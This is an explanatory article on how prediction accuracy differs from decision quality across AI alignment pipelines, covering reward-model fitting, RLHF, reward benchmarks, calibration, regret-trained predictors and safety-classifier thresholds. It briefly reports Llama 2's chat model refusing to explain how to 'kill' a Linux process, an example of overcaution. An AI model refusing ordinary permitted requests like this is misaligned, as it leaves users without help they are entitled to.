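# Estimation Accuracy and Decision Quality in AI Alignment Pipelines

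## Predictions and the decisions made from them

Estimation accuracy is how close a prediction is to the truth. Decision quality is how well things turn out for someone who acts on the prediction. The two often improve together, but a predictor can become more accurate while the decisions based on it turn out worse.

The distinction between predictions and decisions matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, act on predictions at nearly every stage of alignment. They train one model to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train another. They block requests that a classifier rates as likely to be harmful, and they choose which version to release partly by its test scores. They usually check such a predictor by its held-out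 accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct on data not used in training.

### A choice between two roads

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on prediction for optimization problems, gives a small case where the better-fitting predictor leads to the worse choice. A traveller must choose between two roads. The first always costs 1. The cost of the second depends on something the traveller can observe, such as the weather, represented by a number x from 0 to 8. The second road costs more than the first only when x is below about 1, so the best policy is to take the first road in that range and the second road otherwise.

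The first of two predictors of the variable cost is an ordinary least-squares fit, which explains much more of the variation in the data than the second. However, its predictions stay above 1 until x reaches 4, so a traveller who relies on it takes the fixed road when x is between 1 and 4, even though the other road is cheaper there. The second predictor fits the data poorly but crosses 1 in about the right place, so a traveller who relies on it makes nearly the best possible choices.

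The traveller's choice depends only on whether the predicted cost of the variable road is above or below 1. At x = 7 that road is clearly cheaper, so an error there is harmless as long as the prediction stays below 1, but least squares still counts it. Liu also imagines adding 5 to every variable cost at x below 1. A predictor from before the change would then be far off in that region, but the traveller's best choice would stay the same because the variable road was already too expensive there.

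An earlier survey with the same main title, *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), states that minimizing prediction error and minimizing decision error generally lead to different predictors. Accuracy is still compatible with good decisions, since a predictor that was exactly right about both roads would never send the traveller the wrong way. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) makes the relation more precise for a class of optimization problems. One can find the adjustment that most reduces decision error by taking the adjustment that most reduces squared error and removing the parts that do not affect the decision.

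### Estimate, action, loss, decision rule and regret

Some notation helps to keep the steps apart.

- An estimate is a guess at an unknown quantity c from an observation x: ĉ = h(x), where h is the predictor.
- An action is one of the options available: a ∈ A. The traveller has two.
- A loss is the price of an action given the truth: L(a, c). Here it is the cost of the road taken.
- A decision rule turns an estimate into an action: d(ĉ) = the a in A with the smallest L(a, ĉ).
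- Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the smallest loss available: L(d(ĉ), c) − min L(a, c).

When actions have values instead of costs, regret is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. Suppose the variable road costs 0.6 on a day when x is 2. The traveller with the well-fitting predictor incurs a cost of 1, so the regret is 0.4. The traveller with the other predictor has zero regret as long as the predicted cost was below 1.

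One can compute squared error, (ĉ − c)², without knowing what anyone will do with the estimate, which is probably a large part of why accuracy is the standard metric. Computing regret requires a list of options and a value for each, including the ones nobody chose. For some problems, regret bounds limit how much regret a given amount of estimation error can cause, but they do not determine which of two imperfect predictors will lead to the better choice.

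### Where an alignment pipeline relies on predictions

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard account of how developers turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant. They first train it on example instructions and replies. They then collect comparisons between answers, fit a second model to those comparisons, and use its scores to train the assistant further. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early version of this recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step. Current recipes have many more rounds, and some train separate specialist models before combining them, but they involve the same kinds of prediction.

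The table below uses three terms. The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A reward model is a model trained on preference data to score answers, so that developers don't have to ask a person each time. A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers.

| Stage | Predictor | Decision it feeds | Usual accuracy metric |
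|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | A human labeller or a judge | Which answer of a pair enters the data as the better one | Agreement with other labellers |
| Reward model | The reward model's scores on test answers | Which reward model to adopt | Ranking accuracy |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward model's scores on the policy's own answers | Which answers to make more probable, and by how much | Ranking accuracy, carried over from the stage before |
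| Best-of-n at run time | A reward model or a judge | Which of n answers the user sees | Ranking accuracy, or how often the top score goes to the correct answer |
| Safety classifier | The estimated probability that a prompt or answer is harmful | Whether to block it | Share of labelled examples classified correctly |
| Choice of checkpoint | Benchmark scores of saved versions of the model | Which version to keep | Share of benchmark questions answered correctly |
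| Release | Internal evaluations, human ratings and trials with users | Whether to ship the model | Evaluation scores and win rates |

A person who labels data can be called a predictor because the label matters to developers mainly as evidence of what later users will want, and it can be wrong about that. The method relies on comparisons because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

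Benchmark scores are also estimates, since a fixed list of questions gives some indication of how a model will serve people who ask other questions. The team behind Olmo 3, an open language model, tried four learning rates in parallel for one training stage, spending 36 hours on training and about 12 more on evaluating, merging and checking the results. For the final model, the team chose a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over others that did best on chat benchmarks scored by a judge. More precise scores would not have settled that choice, because it depended on what the team wanted the model to be good at.

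Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and WildGuard screen the main model's prompts and answers. They can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and plain accuracy counts these errors equally. Chat models also decide whether to refuse requests themselves. In 2023, Llama 2's chat model declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program.

To decide which model to release, companies can compare two models by serving each to some of their users, which is called A/B testing. They also have internal evaluations that outsiders never see, so outsiders can't tell how well those evaluations predict what happens after launch.

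### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and the probability that a labeller picks A over B is

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), gives an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

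P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The reward model that supplies r is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Training minimizes −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over the pairs. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The loss is therefore largest when the model scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one.

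For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers produce 36 pairs, which overlap heavily, so the team put all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step to avoid overfitting.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. The size of a gap reflects how reliably labellers pick the higher-scoring answer, not how much better that answer is. Labellers may agree almost unanimously about a trivial improvement but split over an important one. For Llama 2, Meta tried to recover some information about how much better an answer was by adding a term for the strength of each preference, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefit.

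### Acting on the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Rejection sampling is similar but uses the selected answers as new training data, so the same scores can produce different training sets depending on the selection rule. Lambert describes an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Keeping the best answer to every prompt selects five answers, one per prompt. Keeping the five highest scores overall selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores only 0.6. The second rule also compares scores across prompts, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt.

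Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient method raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average while lowering the probability of those below it. In symbols, the change to the policy's parameters is proportional to

(r(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where x is now the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and b a baseline such as the average score. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2: the last becomes more probable, the first less so, and the middle two contribute nothing. Some methods, among them the widely used proximal policy optimization, train yet another predictor to estimate the expected reward and use it in the baseline.

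Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can replace the reward model with a rule. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, survey both learned and rule-based rewards and treat each as a proxy for the truth. They also point out a difficulty specific to learned rewards. As training changes the policy, its answers move away from those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Its held-out accuracy was measured on test answers that may no longer resemble the ones it is scoring.

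Developers limit this movement with a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, in this case how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point:

KL(π, π₀) = the sum over answers y of π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model is zero when their distributions agree. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

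For a fixed reward model, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the better-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, although some algorithms rescale scores during training, which reduces the effect. Best-of-n would still select the same answers after the multiplication, because it uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them.

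### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model or judge puts in the same order as the reference labels. *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models, measures it on items that each contain a prompt, an answer verified as better and an answer verified as worse. The reward model scores both answers, and the item counts as a win if the better answer scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and random guessing gives 50%.

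Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses a harder format in which the reward model earns credit only if it scores one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so chance accuracy is 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

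The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores. Since there are 102 prompts on ties (questions with several right answers) and 495 on staying on topic, each ties prompt affects the overall score almost five times as much as each prompt on staying on topic. A developer whose users rarely ask ties questions might reasonably want different weights.

Pairwise accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, so a reward model with higher accuracy can still select a worse answer. Suppose four answers have the true order A, B, C, D. One reward model ranks them B, A, C, D and gets five of the six pairs right, an accuracy of 83%. Another ranks them A, D, C, B and gets three right, or 50%. Best-of-4 sampling returns B with the first model and A with the second. On this prompt, the four-way format of *RewardBench 2* would favour the second model, since it scores only the top position.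 That format would be less informative about reinforcement learning, where the scores of the other three answers also affect the update. Real reward models may rarely differ this sharply, and experiments are needed to determine whether higher benchmark accuracy goes with a better policy after training.

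## When a good estimate produces a good decision

Statistical decision theory gives conditions under which acting on an estimate turns out well. Abraham Wald began publishing on it in 1939, and his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) covered both discrete and continuous data. According to *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019), economists later studied estimation and inference in great depth but mostly neglected how well a procedure performs when someone acts on its output.

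### Wald's framework

A decision maker lists the states of the world that seem possible. One of them, c, is the true state, but the decision maker doesn't know which. Each action a has a loss L(a, c). The decision maker sees some data x, whose distribution depends on the state, and follows a decision function δ that turns any data into an action. The risk of δ in state c is its average loss over the data that state could produce:

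R(δ, c) = E[L(δ(x), c)], averaging over x given c.

There is no reason to use a decision function if another has risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. Excluding such functions usually leaves many candidates, since a function that does well in one state often does badly in another. Statisticians have mainly studied three ways of choosing among them.

- A Bayes rule puts a probability on each state and minimizes the average risk.
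- A minimax rule minimizes the highest risk in any state.
- A minimax-regret rule first subtracts from each risk the smallest loss available in that state, then minimizes the highest remainder.

The Bayes, minimax and minimax-regret rules can all lead to different decisions. Suppose a company's current model draws 7 complaints per thousand conversations. A new model will draw 1 if it is sound and 10 if it has a flaw that testing missed, and the company can collect no more data. If the company thinks the two states are equally likely, it expects 5.5 complaints from the new model, so it adopts that model under the Bayes rule. Under the minimax rule, it keeps the old model, because the worst case is 7 complaints instead of 10. Under the minimax-regret rule, it gives the new model to two thirds of users. That produces 3 complaints if the new model is sound and 9 if it is flawed, in each case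 2 more than the better model would produce alone. Full adoption could produce 3 more than the better model, and keeping the old model could produce 6 more.

A decision function in Wald's sense can go straight from data to action without an estimate. People commonly use a narrower procedure, which Manski calls as-if optimization. They fit a model, then take the action that would be best if the fitted values were exactly right. The traveller who takes the road with the lower predicted cost does this, as does a developer who shows users the answer with the highest reward-model score. Manski mainly recommends judging such a procedure over every state considered possible, including states that the model rules out, because a procedure that is optimal when its model is correct may perform poorly when the model is only an approximation.

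### Largest error and average error

As-if optimization does come with a simple guarantee. Suppose option i is worth v(i) and has the estimate v̂(i), and no estimate is off by more than ε. Let b be the best option and k the one with the highest estimate. The regret from choosing k is

v(b) − v(k) = [v(b) − v̂(b)] + [v̂(b) − v̂(k)] + [v̂(k) − v(k)].

The first bracket is at most ε, because the estimate of b can fall short by at most ε. The second is at most zero, because k has the highest estimate. The third is also at most ε. The regret is therefore at most 2ε, or twice the largest estimation error.

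Choosing the option with the highest estimate can lose as much as twice the largest estimation error. If one option is worth 1 and another 0.8, and both are estimated at 0.9, the largest error is 0.1, but breaking the tie in favor of the worse option loses 0.2.

Average error gives no comparable guarantee. Take 1,000 options, of which 999 are worth 0.5 and have exactly correct estimates. The last is worth 0 and has an estimate of 1. The mean error is 0.001, yet choosing the option with the highest estimate produces a regret of 0.5. The 2ε bound still holds, but because the largest error is 1, it only limits regret to at most 2.

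The same failure can occur when the options differ, so it doesn't depend on having nearly identical options and little to predict. Suppose the values of the 999 options are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their estimates are still exact, and the last option is unchanged. The correlation between estimates and true values is now about 0.98, and the estimates put about 99.8% of pairs in the right order. The chosen option is still worth nothing, and the regret is still 0.5, because the one bad estimate is the highest. Taking a maximum makes overestimated options more likely to be chosen, which is the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse.

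For n options, the regret is at most n times the mean absolute error, because the two errors in the proof can't add up to more than the sum of all the errors. This bound is rarely useful with 1,000 options. With two options, it is the same as saying that the regret is at most the sum of the two errors.

Adding 10 to every estimate raises the mean error by up to 10 but causes no regret, because the order of the options stays the same. The same is true of any change that preserves the order, even if it makes the errors large.

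Averaging errors across separate decisions is less dangerous than averaging them across the options within one decision. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) study problems in which the cost of an action is a weighted sum of unknown quantities, as when a driver adds up the travel times on a route. They bound the average regret by 2B times the average length of the error vector, where B limits the size of any permitted action. B is 1 when the action is to pick one option from a list. An error vector is at least as long as its largest entry, so the bound accounts for a single bad estimate within a decision before averaging across decisions.

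### Errors that cross the boundary

The effect of an estimation error is easy to trace when there are only two actions. Suppose a judge must predict which of two answers a labeller will prefer. Let η(x) be the true probability that the labeller prefers the first answer in pair x, and η̂(x) the judge's estimate. A plug-in classifier picks the first answer when η̂(x) is at least 1/2. Its excess risk is its error rate minus that of the same rule applied to η.

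If η is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.6, the estimate is off by 0.3, but the judge still picks the right answer. If η is 0.55 and the estimate is 0.45, the error is only 0.1, but the judge picks the other answer, and its chance of matching the labeller drops from 0.55 to 0.45. In general, picking the wrong side costs |2η(x) − 1|, which is twice the distance from η(x) to 1/2. An estimate on the wrong side of 1/2 must be at least that distance from the truth. So each mistake costs at most twice the estimation error in that case, and every other error costs nothing. Averaging over cases gives the bound that Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, take as their starting point:

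excess risk ≤ 2 × E|η̂(x) − η(x)|.

Mean error is enough here because the judge makes a separate two-way decision for each pair of answers, so a very bad estimate for one pair can't affect its decision on another. But the bound is often far too pessimistic because it counts errors on both sides of the boundary.

Audibert and Tsybakov obtain a tighter bound by limiting how many cases have η close to 1/2. Their margin assumption is that the share of cases with η within t of 1/2, excluding exact ties, is at most C × t^α for some constants C and α. A larger α means fewer cases near 1/2. Suppose no estimate is off by more than δ. Then an estimate can lead to a worse decision than the true η would only when η is within δ of 1/2. These cases make up at most C × δ^α of the total, and each has an excess risk of at most 2δ, so the overall excess risk is at most 2C × δ^(1+α). If η is spread evenly between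 0 and 1, then C is 2 and α is 1. Errors of up to 0.05 then produce an excess risk of at most 0.01, where the general bound allows 0.1.

If estimation error shrinks like 1/√n with n examples, and α is 1, the excess risk shrinks faster, like 1/n. With this result, Audibert and Tsybakov disproved many statisticians' belief that plug-in classifiers learn more slowly than methods that search directly for the rule with the fewest training errors.

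The boundary is at 1/2 only because both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If one is worse than the other, the boundary moves, for example to 0.95, where a predictor with small errors around 1/2 may have large ones.

### Scoring forecasts for many decisions at once

The person who trains a predictor often doesn't know where the decision boundary will be, or expects it to differ between users. Proper scoring rules suit that situation. A scoring rule assigns a score to a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. Two proper rules are the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, and the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

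The connection with decisions takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a precaution costs t, somewhere between 0 and 1, and going without it costs 1 if some event happens. A user who trusts the forecast q takes the precaution when q is above t. If the event doesn't happen, that user has wasted t whenever t was below q. Averaging this regret over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀^q t dt = q²/2.

If the event does happen, the user has lost 1 − t by going without the precaution whenever t was above q, and the average is

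∫_q¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²/2.

If y is the outcome, 1 or 0, both results equal (q − y)²/2. Half the squared error is therefore the average regret across a family of decision problems, one for each price of the precaution, with all prices weighted equally. At each price, acting on the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, so no other forecast can do better on average, which is why the score is proper.

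Proper scores differ in how they weight each threshold t, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. The log score gives each threshold the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), so it puts much more emphasis on thresholds near 0 and 1. The standard training loss for reward models is a log score for predicting which answer a labeller will choose. Classification accuracy puts all its weight on t = 1/2, so it treats forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same.

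Squared error averages over all the prices a precaution might have, so it can mislead a user who faces only one. Suppose the precaution costs 0.9 and prevents a loss of 1 if the event occurs. The event has a true probability of 0.95 in half of all cases and 0.85 in the rest. Forecaster A gives 0.89 and 0.85, and Forecaster B gives 1 and 0.75. A is more accurate, with a mean squared distance from the true probabilities of about 0.002, compared with 0.006 for B. But a user who follows A never takes the precaution and loses 0.05 on average in each high-risk case, while a user who follows B makes the right choice every time.

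### Calibration and decision calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This is weaker than being accurate. A classifier that gives every prompt a 2% chance of being harmful is calibrated if 2% of prompts are harmful, but nobody could use it to decide which prompts to block.

Users can take a calibrated forecast at face value. Suppose a user can either accept an answer, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, or have someone check it, with a fixed loss of 0.1. The model's stated confidence is 95%, so the expected loss from accepting seems to be 0.05, and the user accepts. If such answers are in fact right 92% of the time, the expected loss is 0.08, and accepting is still the better choice. If they are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is 0.2, twice the loss from checking. Recalibration would correct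 the user's decision in the 80% case without changing which answer the model rates most likely, so the model's accuracy would stay the same.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define calibration by reference to the people who will act on the forecasts. Let p̂(X) be the forecast for input X, L a loss function and δ a rule that turns forecasts into actions. The forecaster is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions and rules if, for each matching pair,

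E[L(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[L(Y, δ(p̂(X)))].

Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast, and Y is the real outcome. A user can compute the left side before seeing any outcomes. The right side is the user's actual loss.

A user whose loss function is in the set has two guarantees. Acting as if the forecast were correct works at least as well as using a rule designed for any other loss function in the set, and the average loss is what the user expected. Both guarantees are about averages over all inputs, so they may not hold in a particular case. They also don't cover rules that use the input as well as the forecast.

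Zhao and colleagues show that older definitions of calibration correspond to particular groups of users. Many papers on neural networks check only confidence calibration, which requires the most likely class to be correct as often as the model's confidence implies. This is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either name a class or say "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. It offers no guarantee to someone who must choose among five medical treatments, each with its own harms for each disease.

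Protecting every possible user requires full calibration of the whole probability vector, and the data needed for this grows exponentially with the number of classes. Decision calibration protects users who choose among a limited number of actions, and the data it needs grows only polynomially. A recalibration procedure for decision calibration adjusts an already trained model, and it led to better decisions than existing methods on images of skin lesions and everyday objects. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with only two actions, although it needs few samples. The paper proposes alternative definitions partly for that reason.

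### Training the predictor on regret

Calibration repairs a predictor after training. A more direct approach is to train it on the quality of the decisions from the start. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduced what is probably the best-known method of this kind. Their loss function, the SPO loss, applies to problems where the cost of a decision w is a weighted sum c·w, with unknown weights c:

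SPO loss = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c).

Here w*(ĉ) is the best decision under the predicted costs ĉ, and w*(c) is the best decision under the true costs c. The SPO loss is the regret from choosing w*(ĉ) instead of w*(c).

Their example is much like the case of the two roads, with a pair of straight lines predicting the two costs. Many different pairs of lines reach an SPO loss of zero on the training data, because the lines only need to cross somewhere in a narrow interval. This is a drawback because the "predictions" no longer forecast anything. If a third road opened, the least-squares predictions would still be informative about the old ones, while predictions trained on the SPO loss might be useless.

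The SPO loss is also hard to minimize in small steps, because that requires a slope to follow. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the decision switches. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a substitute, SPO+, that is never below the SPO loss. It is also convex, so an algorithm descending it can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

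For two options, SPO+ is simple. If the true costs differ by g and the prediction puts the difference at ĝ, counting it as positive when the order is right, then

SPO+ loss = max(0, g − 2ĝ).

On the day the fixed road costs 1 and the variable road costs 0.6, g is 0.4. Predicting 1.2 for the variable road gives ĝ = −0.2 and an SPO+ loss of 0.8, compared with a true regret of 0.4. Predicting 0.9 leads to the right choice, but the loss is still 0.2 because the predicted margin is only 0.1. The loss is zero for predictions of 0.8 or lower. Unlike squared error, SPO+ loss never penalizes a prediction for underestimating the better road's cost.

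Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes expected regret, given unlimited data and conditions that include symmetric noise. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends this to finite data by bounding the regret that can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses SPO+ because the loss it replaces is so hard to minimize.

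Least squares has the same unlimited-data property, so Elmachtoub and Grigas compared the two in simulations. The task was to find the lowest-cost path across a grid with 40 edges, predicting the cost of each edge from five features. All the methods they trained used linear models except a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). The true costs were polynomials of the features, with degrees from 1 to 8. At degrees 1 and 2, the linear methods performed about equally, with least squares slightly ahead when there was noise. As the degree rose and linear models fit the costs less well, SPO+ generally performed best. The random forest could in principle learn any of these relationships, but it matched SPO+ only with 5,000 training examples, the largest number they tried.

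### When ordinary estimation does better

These simulations suggest that training on regret helps when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth. More surprisingly, it can hurt when the model is well specified, meaning that some setting does.

Hu and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. The action is a number z between −1 and 1, and its loss is Y × z, where Y equals x plus noise and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best action is 1 when x is negative and −1 when x is positive. The predictor has the form x − θ, so the chosen action switches at θ instead of at 0, and the average regret is θ²/2. Least squares on n examples estimates θ with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The expected regret is therefore σ²/(2n), or 0.0005 when σ² = 1 and n = 1,000.

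The alternative is to pick the θ whose decisions would have produced the lowest loss on the training data. In simulations, this method's regret fell roughly as n^(−2/3). Ten times as much data cut its regret to about a fifth, and cut that of least squares to a tenth. This method does worse because it discards information. Moving θ between two neighbouring observations changes no decision in the training data, so the training loss stays the same. Least squares also uses how far each observation lies from the line.

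The advantage extends beyond this example. Hu and colleagues consider linear problems with a well-specified model and a condition on close calls, such as the margin assumption. They show that the regret from estimating first and then optimizing shrinks like n^(−(1+α)/2) for many standard estimators. The best general guarantee for the direct method shrinks like n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), which is slower when α is positive.

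Elmachtoub himself later reached a similar conclusion for smooth nonlinear problems. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares fitting a model by maximum likelihood with choosing the parameters that give the lowest decision loss on the data. If the model is well specified, regret shrinks like 1/n under both methods, so the paper compares the whole distribution of regret. With enough data, maximum likelihood is no more likely than the other method to exceed any given level of regret, because regret near the best decision behaves like a squared error in the parameters, and maximum likelihood estimates parameters about as precisely as the data allow. When the model is misspecified, the ranking reverses. A third method, which uses no model and takes the decision that would have had the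 lowest loss on past data, comes last in the well-specified case and first in the misspecified one.

Least squares can still produce good decisions when the model is not exactly right, as no real model is. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues used the same kind of grid, with true costs that were fifth-degree polynomials. A linear model with the correct terms did better with least squares, while one with the wrong terms did better with SPO+, although its regret could still be large. They then tried a flexible kernel method, which can approximate the true costs but cannot represent them exactly. Least squares did almost as well there as with the correct model, and SPO+ had higher regret. A more flexible predictor may therefore be a better remedy for misspecification than a different loss function.

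It isn't obvious which of these cases a reward model resembles. A large language model is very flexible, which favours ordinary estimation. But the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single strength, and no set of strengths can represent a group of labellers who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. More data or a larger network would not fix this. These experiments also tested predictors on cases like those in the training data, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers for the reward model to score.

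### Objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to each action, then uses the predictions to plan. Researchers usually train the predictor, called a dynamics model, to give high likelihood to the next state observed, but they judge the whole system by the reward it collects. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between these two goals and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure called the half-cheetah run.

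"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares the likelihood of dynamics models on several datasets with the reward each model earned, using 1,000 models for a cart-pole task and 2,400 for a half-cheetah task. When the test data came from expert performances, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more, though with a good deal of scatter. When the data covered the full range of possible situations, there was no clear relationship. For the same models and task, held-out likelihood may therefore be informative or nearly worthless, depending on which situations the test data contain.

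On the cart task, reward peaked at a very different point in training from the one where validation error was lowest. A developer who saved the version with the lowest validation error would therefore have missed the one with the highest reward.

Lambert and colleagues then deliberately built a model that had a high likelihood but led to poor control. They started with a model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward while penalizing any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The two models' plans were similar except around one moment, when a small change in the predictions led to a quite different action. Because the researchers were looking for such a model, this result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one; the large collections of models are better evidence on that.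 It does show that a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee better control.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a later survey, reports that predictive accuracy often fails to correlate with the quality of actions, and sorts the many proposed remedies into categories. The original paper's remedy was to give more weight in training to situations close to those on the best path. This helped on the cart task when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path beforehand. Performance declined when the training data lay too close to the best path, because the controller sometimes strayed from the path and the model had learned too little about what happens away from it.

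## Setting thresholds: error costs, rare events and abstention

A safety classifier scores each request, and the company running it sets a threshold, which is the score a request must reach to be blocked. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Suppose the score p is a calibrated probability that the request is harmful. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning a harmful request that gets through, and F the cost of a false block. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Letting the request through has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

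p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false block are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the company should block even a request that is 99% likely to be harmless.

The probability p has to reflect the share of requests that are harmful, even though that share doesn't appear in this formula. Developers often train and test classifiers on data that is about half harmful, and the resulting probabilities are much too high for ordinary traffic. To correct a score of 95%, developers can convert it to odds, which are 19 to 1 on balanced data. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%.

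### When harmful requests are rare

If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will block 950 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

The classifier's accuracy is 95%. Never blocking anything would be 99.9% accurate, but it would miss all 1,000 harmful requests. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, those misses do as much harm as 1,000,000 false blocks. The classifier's 50 misses and 49,950 false blocks do as much harm as 50 × 1,000 + 49,950 = 99,950 false blocks, about a tenth as much as never blocking.

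Blocking those requests is right at this cost ratio because the 2% figure, though low, is well above the 0.1% threshold. The classifier is worth using only when a miss is between about 53 and about 19,000 times as bad as a false block. Below that range the company should block nothing, and above it the company should block everything.

A test on balanced or mostly harmful data can reveal little about a classifier's false alarms. One example is the classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and announced in 2025. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96.2%. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts must therefore have been harmful, a far higher share than in real conversations. Even if 200 of the prompts were harmless,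 finding no false alarms among them would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations on nuclear topics would produce 15,000 false alarms.

The classifier produced some false alarms after deployment. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, then identified them as harmless. Anthropic believes the classifier works well on real traffic, but its announcement includes no error rates for that traffic.

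### ROC area and net benefit

Developers often compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly blocked, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is one measure of ranking accuracy, and equals 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

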